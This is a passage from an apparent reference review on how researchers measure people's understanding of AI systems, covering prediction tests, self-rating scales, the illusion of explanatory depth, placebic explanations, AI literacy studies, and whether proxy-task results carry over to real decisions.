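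Free-form output is harder to score than yes-or-no answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the counterfactual test to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped people predict the summaries, but left much room for improvement with the medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues think the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. An explanation of one medical suggestion can't convey everything else the model has learned about medicine, which a person might need to predict the next suggestion.

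In some studies, people predict only whether a model will be right. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people judging how a model would do on one question based on whether it had succeeded or failed on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations did not match the models' abilities. Such predictions help people decide when to rely on a model. But someone who correctly expects an error may not know what the wrong answer will be, so the scores are not comparable with those from forward simulation.

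Language models can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives its usual answer nine times in ten, a person who always predicts that answer will average only 90%. Researchers should run each test case several times before the study, and either drop the unstable cases or report the highest score anyone could expect to reach.

### AI systems as predictors

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, many researchers now have another AI make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations of 18 language models this way. Five models, including some of the 18, predicted the tested models' answers to 7,000 changed questions, such as whether a patient with a slightly different profile has heart disease. To keep the changed questions realistic, the researchers chose cases from real datasets that differed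 from the original in at most two features.

They scored the result as the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Colin and colleagues instead divided accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, which gives 1.08 for the same rise, so a study's figures depend on which formula it uses. By the first formula, explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%, and the people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5%, though on different questions.

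Explanations can also mislead AI predictors. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two language models. After researchers trained those models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI predictors can make predictions without using the explanation.

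None of these scores measures what a person has understood. Hong and Roth also had AI judges predict GPT-4's answers to the questions their volunteers saw. The AI and human predictions matched about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

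## Asking people how well they understand

Many studies ask people to rate their own understanding because this is quick and easy. A rating takes a few seconds, whereas a prediction test needs dozens of cases per person and a comprehension test needs an answer key. How far a rating can be trusted depends partly on what people think they are rating.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues wrote the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for studies of XAI. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process being explained. Users fill in the scale after working with the system and its explanations. The draft had nine statements, and for the hiring system, some of them would read:

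- I understand this explanation of how the hiring system works.
- This explanation of how the hiring system works has sufficient detail.
- This explanation of how the hiring system works tells me how to use it.

Other statements in the draft concern whether the explanation is satisfying, seems complete, serves the user's goals, and helps the user judge when to trust the system, so the scale mixes structural and operational understanding. Suppose one hiring manager gives 5 out of 5 for the first statement above and 1 for the third, another does the reverse, and their totals are the same. A researcher who publishes only totals can't tell which manager feels able to use the system. The first statement is also about the explanation rather than the system, so a manager can truthfully agree that she understood every sentence and still know little about the system if the explanation left most of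 it out.

Hoffman and colleagues checked the draft in two ways. First, 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Each statement's score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning that half the judges approved of it. If 25 of the 35 approve, the score is (25 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.43. The averages for different groups of judges ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, so some fell below the minimum of 0.50 that Hoffman and colleagues cite. They also counted "useful" as approval, while the standard method counts only "essential". The statements had a high internal consistency of 0.86, but this shows only that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others.

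Second, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was not statistically significant (p < .08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so this was an easy test.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but this evidence is not enough to show this, because neither check compared people's ratings with what they knew about the thing explained. A high score is evidence that people liked an explanation and felt that they understood it. A researcher who wants to claim that they did understand it has to test them.

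### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people's ratings of their own understanding fall when they have to explain something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
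3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answer a question about each of the four that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

Later ratings were consistently lower than the first ones. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their view, people believe they know the causes of things in much more detail than they do, and realize this only when they try to write the details down.

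The effect was more than general overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil ran the same kind of test on knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) and procedures (such as how to cook pasta). *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the illusion was much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures. One of the procedures was making an international phone call, and people can judge fairly well whether they know how to do that.

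If the same is true of AI systems, people will overrate their structural understanding more than their operational understanding. This is plausible. A hiring manager who tries to override a rank sees at once whether it worked, and can remember the result when asked how well she knows the controls. But she may use the system for years without anything contradicting her idea of how it combines test scores with experience, just as nothing contradicted the office worker's belief that a manager was setting the door display by hand.

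This inference may not extend to people who are new to an AI system. The procedures in the 2002 research were routines that people had carried out many times. A new user has no such record of success and failure, and could be as wrong about how well they can operate the system as about how it works.

### What people think they are rating

Part of the illusion may come from an ambiguous question. People who ask "How does this work?" may want to know the mechanism, but someone holding a new wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press. If people first rate how well they can use a zipper and then, after trying to explain how it works, rate how well they understand its mechanism, their ratings will fall even if both were accurate.

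Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students received the original instructions, and others were told to rate how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings. The drop in ratings after explaining was 0.6 standard deviations smaller in the second group, where it disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. So a good part of the drop, at least for these two objects, came from people changing what they were rating.

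Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, lowered people's ratings of their own understanding without asking them to explain anything. They asked 329 students to rate, on a 7-point scale, how well they understood how each of 41 devices works. Half the students saw pictures of whole devices, such as a stapler, and gave an average rating of 5.37. The other half saw pictures of the same devices opened up or taken apart, and gave an average rating of 4.22. Their ratings were lower for every device except the spray bottle.

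The pictures may have lowered ratings simply by showing people parts they did not recognize, so Zemla and Corral used no pictures in a second experiment. Before rating each device, some of the 381 students judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism, such as how scars heal, was true or false. Others judged a statement about what something, such as an alarm clock, is for, and a third group judged no statements.

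| What students judged before each rating | Average rating of their understanding |
|---|---|
| A statement about a mechanism | 4.84 |
| A statement about a function | 5.10 |
| Nothing | 5.11 |

The last two figures are almost identical, which suggests that people think about use and purpose unless prompted to consider the mechanism. Zemla and Corral warn against relying on this inference, since finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, and a series of hard questions may make people feel less competent in general. Neither experiment tested what students knew about the devices, so the lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

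Researchers should specify which kind of understanding they are asking about. They could ask the hiring manager how well she could describe which inputs determine a rank and how the system combines them, and separately how well she could get an applicant with a wrong date ranked correctly. If they only ask "How well do you understand the system?", she has to choose which kind to rate, and she will probably choose the second.

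### The illusion with AI explanations

Many explainable AI methods explain one output at a time and leave users to work out how the system behaves in general. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, found that such explanations give people without technical training an illusion of explanatory depth. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fell once they had to apply it.

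For example, an explanation of April's rank in the hiring system might say that her test score helped her and her two years of counted experience held her back. This is easy to follow, and after reading a few like it, a manager may feel that she knows how the system weighs test scores and experience. But April's case doesn't show that experience makes no difference for anyone who scored below 70. The manager may discover the gap in her understanding only when a researcher asks her to predict the group of an applicant who scored 65 and has ten years of experience.

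However, a drop in ratings may not mean that people have discovered a gap in their knowledge of the system. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. If a manager rates her understanding of the hiring system lower after failing to explain a zipper, the drop can't come from discovering a gap in her knowledge of the hiring system. To attribute the drop to the AI, a study needs a second group that does an equally hard task on another subject, and preferably a third that just rates itself twice. It also needs the test scores, because a person who did well may have lost confidence for no good reason.

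Direct comparisons of ratings with test scores give mixed results:

- *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared explanations that show how an algorithm works with Shapley explanations, which state how much each input contributed to one output. People found the first kind more understandable but scored higher on the test of understanding with the second.
- In a study covered by *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, explanations that showed a system's inner workings raised test scores but had no significant effect on how well people felt they understood.
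- In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), participants who were confident in using SHAP, a method for producing Shapley explanations, also tended to answer correctly.
- *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people rated as easy the explanations whose stated content they understood best.

In the last study, people understood the content of the explanations that everyone found easiest well, but did badly on questions about what those explanations left unspecified. A feeling of ease may therefore be a fair guide to whether someone has understood what an explanation says, but a poor one to whether they know what it leaves out.

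The 2021 comparison also gives a reason to doubt that people judge their operational understanding well. Participants thought that Shapley explanations would help them act on the algorithm's decisions. But the explanations did not show the other values an input could take, so participants could not predict what would happen if they changed an input. They had overrated their ability to intervene, which they had never had a chance to test.

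### Explanations with nothing in them

If people can be satisfied by an explanation that contains no information, a satisfaction score can't show that an explanation taught them anything. Psychologists call these empty explanations placebic, after the placebo. The term comes from experiments in which Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations with actionable ones, which give people new information they can use. Participants chose the age at which an imaginary person should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetime. The correct ages came from an online calculator. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The actionable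 one was that this person will live long and should therefore claim later, to get higher monthly payments.

The 189 participants, in three groups of 63, practiced on ten cases and then took a test with ten more. Two of the groups received explanations, but only during practice. On the test, people who had received actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant (p = .0025). The actionable group's error was not significantly lower than that of the group without explanations (p = .073), although the actionable group earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy.

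Participants then rated three things on 7-point scales, each with three statements.

| Rating | Example of what people agreed or disagreed with | Actionable compared with placebic | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice | It prepared them well for the test | No significant difference (p = .45) | −.39 |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | They enjoyed the agent | Equal to within half a point | −.07 |
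| Explanatory power | The explanations helped them understand the cases | No significant difference (p = .09) | −.32 |

Shymanski and colleagues conclude that users are just as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. Their data support this for satisfaction with the agent, but two of the three statements behind that rating were about enjoyment, and there is no reason enjoying an agent should depend on learning from it. When people rated whether the explanations had helped them understand, the group given actionable explanations had a somewhat higher average. The study was too small to show either that this difference is real or that it is negligible.

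People who gave higher ratings on the two questions that did ask about learning made smaller errors. People may therefore have some sense of how much they have learned. However, participants saw their error and their bonus after each test case, before they filled in the survey, so they may have been reporting how well they had just done. To test whether people can judge their own understanding, researchers should collect the ratings before giving any feedback.

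The experiment also provides little evidence about how well people understand an AI system, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and people had to learn how pension rules work. It mainly shows that a satisfaction score can miss a real difference in learning.

### Ratings and tests of AI literacy

The largest comparisons of self-ratings with test scores concern AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of AI and the ability to use it and judge its results. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used both measures with 288 practicing and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated themselves on statements such as being skilled at using AI for daily tasks, and answered multiple-choice questions set in realistic situations. In one question, they had to choose which of four classroom tasks called for a high chatbot "temperature," a setting that makes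 output more varied when raised; the correct answer was brainstorming.

Zhang and colleagues grouped the ratings into four subjects and the test questions into three, which gave 12 correlations. All were weak, ranging from .07 to .24. The highest was between teachers' ratings of their grasp of AI concepts and their scores on conceptual questions, where the ratings accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Measurement error in short scales weakens correlations, but a standard correction would raise .24 only to about .3.

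Teachers were no more accurate in judging their skill in using AI than in judging their knowledge of concepts. Their ratings of their own use correlated at .10 with the test questions on practical and ethical use, and at .18 with the conceptual questions. This doesn't support the idea that people judge their operational understanding best, though a multiple-choice question about using a chatbot only indirectly measures whether someone can use one.

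*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, September 2026) pooled three earlier studies that had correlated people's overall self-rating with their overall test score. The studies found correlations of .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 and .05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation for all 2,765 people was .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. When Verí added an average of the 12 correlations from Taiwan, the pooled correlation rose to .079.

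These numbers are less reliable than the sample size suggests. One research program produced all three studies, and all three used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest study supplies 77% of the weight, but its reported correlation and p-value are inconsistent. A correlation of .05 among 2,131 people would have a p-value of about .02, but the study reports .11, so the correlation may come from fewer people. Without that study, the pooled correlation is .107, with an interval so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Verí also had not finished extracting results from some other studies that might have qualified. Still, every correlation in this literature review and in the Taiwanese study is at most .24, and two tests of the same thing would correlate much more strongly. The test used with the 514 people correlated at .58 with a different objective test.

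Correlation measures whether people who think they know more really do know more, so a low correlation does not mean that people overestimate themselves. Suppose four hiring managers each predict 20 of the system's answers and get 8, 10, 12 and 14 right. If they guess that they got 12, 14, 16 and 18, every guess is 4 too high, but the correlation is a perfect 1. If they guess 12, 8, 14 and 10, their average guess is exactly right, but the correlation is zero. To measure overconfidence, researchers need the rating and the score in the same units, which they can get by asking people how many answers they think they got right.

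Zhang and colleagues sorted their 288 teachers into profiles, labeling 43 as overestimating their AI literacy and 59 as underestimating it. Because they first converted all scores to distances from the group's average, the labels only compare teachers with one another. If all 288 had overestimated themselves by the same amount, the profiles would have looked the same.

All these studies are about AI in general. A teacher who knows what the temperature setting does may not know how her school's grading software reaches a mark, and she might rate her knowledge of that software more or less accurately than her knowledge of AI as a whole. The results are a reason to doubt people's ratings of how well they understand a particular system, but they do not show how far off those ratings are.

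### When a rating is the right measure

Sometimes a researcher wants to know about the feeling itself. A company that wants to know whether rejected applicants feel they have received a proper answer has to ask them. April's score on a test of how the ranking system works would be no substitute. Verí defends self-report for this reason. It suits studies of people's confidence, what training they think they need and whether they feel they have improved. It becomes a problem when an employer uses it to decide who is competent.

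A feeling of understanding may also affect what people do next. Someone who thinks she understands a system has little reason to ask for another explanation, whether or not she is right. Zemla and Corral suggest that people who notice gaps in their knowledge of a mechanism may look for more information, though they did not test this. A researcher studying whether users will open a second explanation or read the manual should therefore measure both what users know and how well they think they understand.

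Ratings are also needed to find people who are confidently wrong. In the AuPair experiment, listeners without structural training grew more confident over five days while their scores stayed about the same, and researchers could not have detected that growing confidence from the scores alone. Two hiring managers who both predict 10 of 20 answers correctly have learned equally little, but one who believes she got 18 right is less likely to check the system's rankings than one who believes she was guessing.

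## When people predict correctly but describe the wrong rule

A hiring manager might predict 18 of a system's 20 answers correctly and then describe a rule that the system doesn't use. Her score suggests that she understands the system, but her description suggests otherwise. Baer and colleagues, whose heat maps came up in the section on prediction, tested the same people both ways and found that some predicted well but described the wrong rule.

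### Two hundred people and a simulated AI

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at curves on a graph and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. There was no real AI. Baer and colleagues made each curve from a line that wandered up and down at random, then added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The peak or valley took up 15% of the curve and could be anywhere along it. The random line had bumps of similar size, so to help people find the one that mattered, a heat map shaded the part of the curve that supposedly determined the AI's decision.

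The four groups differed in how correct their heat maps were. In one group, the shading covered all of the real peak or valley. In the others, it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%, and the rest fell on a neighboring part of the curve unrelated to the class. Everyone took a forward-simulation test with 20 training cases and 20 test cases, and the heat maps stayed on the screen throughout. Guessing would give an accuracy of .5.

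Participants then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Coders scored a description as right if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the curve's overall trend. A third category covered people who found no pattern or described only the heat map.

| Correctness of the heat map | People | Average accuracy | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
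|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount between 85% and 70% correctness (p = .006). The drop between 100% and 85% was not statistically significant (p = .059), but the experiment could not rule out a meaningful loss there. It did rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more between 70% and 55%. Every group had some kind of heat map, so the results don't show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help them.

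With fully correct heat maps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed close to chance, a split that the averages don't show. With heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above .75.

### Who could state the rule

Baer and colleagues counted accuracy as high if it was at least .8, or 16 of the 20 test cases. Someone who guesses scores that high only about 6 times in 1,000, so luck can't explain many of the high scores. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people had high accuracy. Of these, 12 stated the right rule, 9 a wrong one and 2 none.

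| | Accuracy of .8 or more | Accuracy below .8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the right rule | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Stated a wrong rule or none | 11 | 26 | 37 |
| Total | 23 | 28 | 51 |

The strength of the link can be expressed as phi, a correlation for two yes-or-no measures. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Phi is not in the published results, but it follows from the table:

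(12 × 26 − 2 × 11) / √(14 × 37 × 23 × 28) = 290 / 578 ≈ .50

This is a fairly strong link. More people predicted well than stated the rule, so phi could not have exceeded .68 even if all 14 people who stated the rule had predicted well. Twelve of those 14 did, so stating the rule was a good sign that a person could predict. Not stating it was a much weaker sign that they couldn't, because 11 of the other 37 people also predicted well.

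When the heat maps were 85% correct, only 8 of the 17 people who stated the rule scored at least .8. This may be because people who know the rule can still judge the wrong bump when the shading is partly in the wrong place. All six people who stated the rule in the two lowest groups also scored below .8. The difference between 12 of 14 and 8 of 17 could still be chance (p is about .06 by this reference's calculation).

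Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, including one about whether they understood how the AI works. Averaged over the four groups, no rating had a correlation with accuracy above .24. The correlations were .28 to .43 in the group that saw fully correct heat maps and mostly near zero in the others. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are fully correct.

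The two lowest groups are weak evidence for this, because hardly anyone in them had learned to predict. If everyone had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about .11. The actual figures were .131 and .125, so the differences in score were mostly luck, which ratings can't track. The 85% group had more real differences, but with 51 people, a correlation near zero is uncertain by almost .3 in either direction. The evidence is clearer that people's confidence fell less than their ability. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% and 37% in the two groups that predicted little better than chance. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

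None of this explains how 11 people predicted so well without stating the rule. At least four explanations are possible, and each needs a different follow-up test.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

Some participants may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it, much as native speakers use grammar they can't explain. In an influential study, *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984), people practiced controlling simulated systems, including a sugar factory. Practice made them better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through what they were doing.

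Later work cast doubt on how deep this separation goes. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, revisited the sugar factory task and found little evidence that people couldn't consciously access the skill. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed many such experiments. They accepted that people often perform better than they can explain, but argued that open-ended questions miss much of what people know, because people can recognize things they can't recall without a prompt.

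In one experiment, people memorized strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They could then judge whether new strings followed the rules with 79% accuracy, but couldn't state the rules. In a later, similar experiment, participants rated how familiar various pairs of letters were. Only 3 of the 25 pairs they had seen in training seemed less familiar than any new pair. A computer model that used only the frequency of letter pairs judged the strings about as well as people did. People had apparently learned letter pairs rather than the rules, and could show this when asked about the pairs.

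A recognition test would be a good follow-up for the curves. The researcher could show a shaded curve and a list of possible rules, and ask which one the AI uses. Someone who picks peaks and valleys after failing to write that rule down probably knew more than they wrote. But the list might also give people the idea for the first time. To check for this, the researcher should give the same list to people who predicted badly. If they choose the right rule just as often, people are getting the rule from the list, and the test doesn't show who already knew it.

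### A wrong rule that works

A person may also be honestly describing a rule that happens to give the right answers. Shanks and St. John warn that researchers can ask about one rule while people succeed by using another that is correlated with it.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 participants each saw a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, practiced with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. About 8% of them, roughly 100 people, were right at least 80% of the time even though their description of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all. For comparison, 133 participants gave a description that matched it strongly or completely.

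One participant predicted that shorter posts would rank first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm ranked posts by a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two others scored nearly perfectly by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although the algorithm was counting words such as "I" and "my". When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, ranking them by replies, retweets or views gave the same answer for every pair that Popowski and colleagues compared.

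This explanation fits only some wrong descriptions of the curves. The random line wandered in the same way for both classes, so someone who went by the overall trend would have scored close to .5. A person who predicted well and wrote "trend" must have been using something else. A rule about the shaded part, such as how high it was on the graph, could have done better.

Researchers can then test people on cases where their stated rule and the real one give different answers. The manager in the section on prediction, for example, predicts "yes" for older applicants, but the system favors long experience. A researcher could give her ten files of young applicants with long experience and older applicants with little. If she goes by age, she will get nearly all of them wrong. She would get about five right by guessing, so a score far below that is strong evidence that she uses the rule she described.

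### Using an explanation without learning about the system

People can also learn to use an explanation without learning what the system does. Suppose a chart explains each hiring decision, with green bars for facts that helped the applicant and red bars for facts that hurt. A manager who predicts "yes" whenever there is more green than red may be right nearly every time. She has learned to read the chart but might not be able to name any fact the system uses.

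Baer and colleagues consider this possibility for the people who predicted well but named the wrong feature. Their test could not rule it out because the heat maps were still visible. Across all four groups, 23 people wrote only about the shading, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", which is true but doesn't explain how the AI tells the two classes apart.

A researcher can find out whether people's knowledge depends on the explanation by removing it and testing them again. The manager with the colored bars would then have to guess. With the curves, the researcher would have to enlarge the peaks and valleys, because nobody could reliably find the original ones without shading. The rest of the curve should not be flat, because people might then respond to the only visible shape whether or not they knew that the AI used it.

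A person can also understand what an explanation shows but draw conclusions about the system that it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with an AI that scored people's applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. One explanation showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. All nine read this correctly, but four also wrongly assumed that it showed how the score would change if the applicant's details changed. Another explanation, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, used curves to show how the score would change if one fact changed. All nine wrongly took features of these curves, such as steepness, as a sign of how important each fact had been to the current score.

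Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because people need to know details an explanation leaves out to see which conclusions it doesn't support. Showing people several explanations together did not reliably correct their mistakes. One person used the ICE curves to infer which facts were most important, saw that the other explanation seemed to agree, and took the agreement as proof that the curves could be read that way.

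Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people, each with one of the two kinds of explanation. Some saw only the explanation. Others could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question. A third group used the full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that also gave them another explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions without the chatbot. The explanation answered four of them, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

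| Help before the test | Importance of each fact: answerable questions | Importance of each fact: unanswerable questions | ICE curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People expect test questions to have answers, so the lowest scores may exaggerate how much they misread. The chatbots may also have taught them that "cannot tell" is often correct, but their scores on the answerable questions rose, and choosing "cannot tell" more often should have lowered them. The experiment had no chatbot that offered another explanation without pointing out the limits of the original, so it can't show whether pointing them out was necessary. Xuan and colleagues left this version out because it had failed to correct people's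 mistakes in the interviews.

A test with only answerable questions would have missed most of these errors. People who make them may also seem confident. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognized its limits.

Baer and colleagues could have added a question of this kind to their experiment by asking whether the position of the shading alone reveals the class. It doesn't, because they placed the peaks and valleys at random. A participant who thinks that shading on the left means Class A has misunderstood the explanation. Another might know that the shading marks the decisive part but think that the AI measures that part's length, which is a misunderstanding of the system. Both descriptions of the AI would count as wrong, but the two participants need different help.

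### Short answers and coding errors

Finally, some of the 11 people may have known the rule but described it too briefly or vaguely for the coders to recognize. Two coders independently read all 200 descriptions, agreed on 173 (kappa = .745), and settled the other 27 (13.5%) by discussion. If the final codes were wrong 13.5% of the time, the errors would affect only one or two of the 11 people, so inconsistent coding probably doesn't account for all 11.

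However, two coders can agree on an answer and both misjudge it. They might mark someone wrong for writing that the line "goes up" in the shaded part when that person meant a peak. Baer and colleagues also point out that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as right even if the person did not fully understand the rule, which might explain why some people who stated the rule predicted badly.

A short interview would help, in which the participant could draw a typical curve for each class or explain a few predictions with the curves in view. Researchers could also avoid coders altogether by giving each description to a newcomer, who uses it to predict the same 20 cases. If the newcomer does as well as the person who wrote the description, it contains a usable rule, regardless of how coders rated it. That rule may not be the one the system uses, so the set should include cases that a plausible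 but wrong rule would predict incorrectly.

Shanks and St. John describe an experiment with letter strings. People paused during training to tell an imaginary partner how to recognize correct strings, and other participants then worked from these instructions. The people who had done the training performed better, so their instructions had left something out. It may have been knowledge they couldn't express, or that didn't come to mind when they gave the instructions.

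### Combining the follow-up tests

No single follow-up can distinguish all four explanations. For instance, someone with a skill they can't describe and someone who wrote a careless answer would both predict well without the heat map. The table below, made for this reference, shows what a researcher should expect from a person who predicted well but did not state the right rule.

| Likely reason | Cases on which the stated rule fails | Cases without the explanation | Interview with examples |
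|---|---|---|---|
| Has a skill they can't put into words | Predicts well | Predicts well | Still can't state the rule, but may recognize it |
| Uses a wrong rule that usually works | Predicts badly | Depends on the rule | States the same wrong rule |
| Can use the explanation but doesn't know the system | Predicts well if the explanation is visible | Predicts badly | Describes how to read the explanation |
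| Wrote a short or unclear answer | Predicts well | Predicts well | States the right rule |

People who stated no rule can skip the first of these tests, since there is nothing to contradict. The results will be less clear-cut than those in the table, because a person may have part of the right rule and rely on the explanation for the rest.

In the group given fully correct heat maps, 11 of 51 people predicted well without stating the rule. They may have had different reasons, so a researcher needs enough of them to follow up. At the same rate, a study would need to give about 200 people fully correct heat maps to find 43 such people. It should also run the follow-ups in the same session, before people forget what they were doing, and show the list of possible rules last so that it can't influence the other answers.

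## Whether test results carry over to real decisions

A hiring manager who can predict a system's answers and state its rule may still accept its mistakes when she decides whom to interview. Many tests of understanding are proxy tasks, which are simplified versions of the real task, and predicting the AI's output is a common example. An employer who uses a prediction test to choose between two explanations assumes that the explanation with the better score will also lead to better hiring.

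### One set of meals, two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this assumption with 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI answered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. It was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of plates that it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Some of its mistakes were easy to see, such as a list that included avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

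In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They could see how much fat each meal contained, so that the experiment would test what they knew about the AI and not about food. In the second, 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal was over the limit. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who had explanations saw examples for half the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

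| Measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI when predicting (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI when deciding (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction scores did not favor either kind of explanation. But when people made their own decisions, they overcame more of the AI's mistakes when it gave examples (p = .01), even though they trusted it more when it listed ingredients (p = .01). After the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that gave examples, but after making their own decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients.

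### The role of attention

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but someone deciding about a meal can skip the explanation and accept the answer. In the prediction task, people found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided this effort by relying on the AI, and perhaps thought an AI with more demanding explanations must be more competent. They did not ask people in the decision task how demanding the explanations were, so this part of their account is a guess.

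Some support comes from a third study, in which 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the same food decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the examples, like most people in the prediction task. If only 37% of people preferred examples, as in the online decision task, the chance of eight or more out of 11 preferring them would be about 2%. Talking about the explanations may have made these people pay more attention to them. But students in a laboratory differ from online workers in other ways, and these students agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result. The study therefore supports the account of people's preferences better than the account of their decisions. People who think aloud may also use a system differently than they would in silence.

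Inattention can't be the whole reason that prediction scores fail to carry over to decisions. In the first apartment-price experiment, people had to predict the model's price just before they gave their own estimate, so they had been thinking about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the people who predicted best felt more confident in the model than those given eight features and no formula, but followed it no more closely.

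### How much the food study shows

The results of the two food experiments differed less on performance than on trust, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either task. In the decision task, the figures in the table imply accuracy of about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists. Each person saw only three of the AI's mistakes with each kind of explanation, so the gap between 63% and 48% is less than half a meal per person. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still small.

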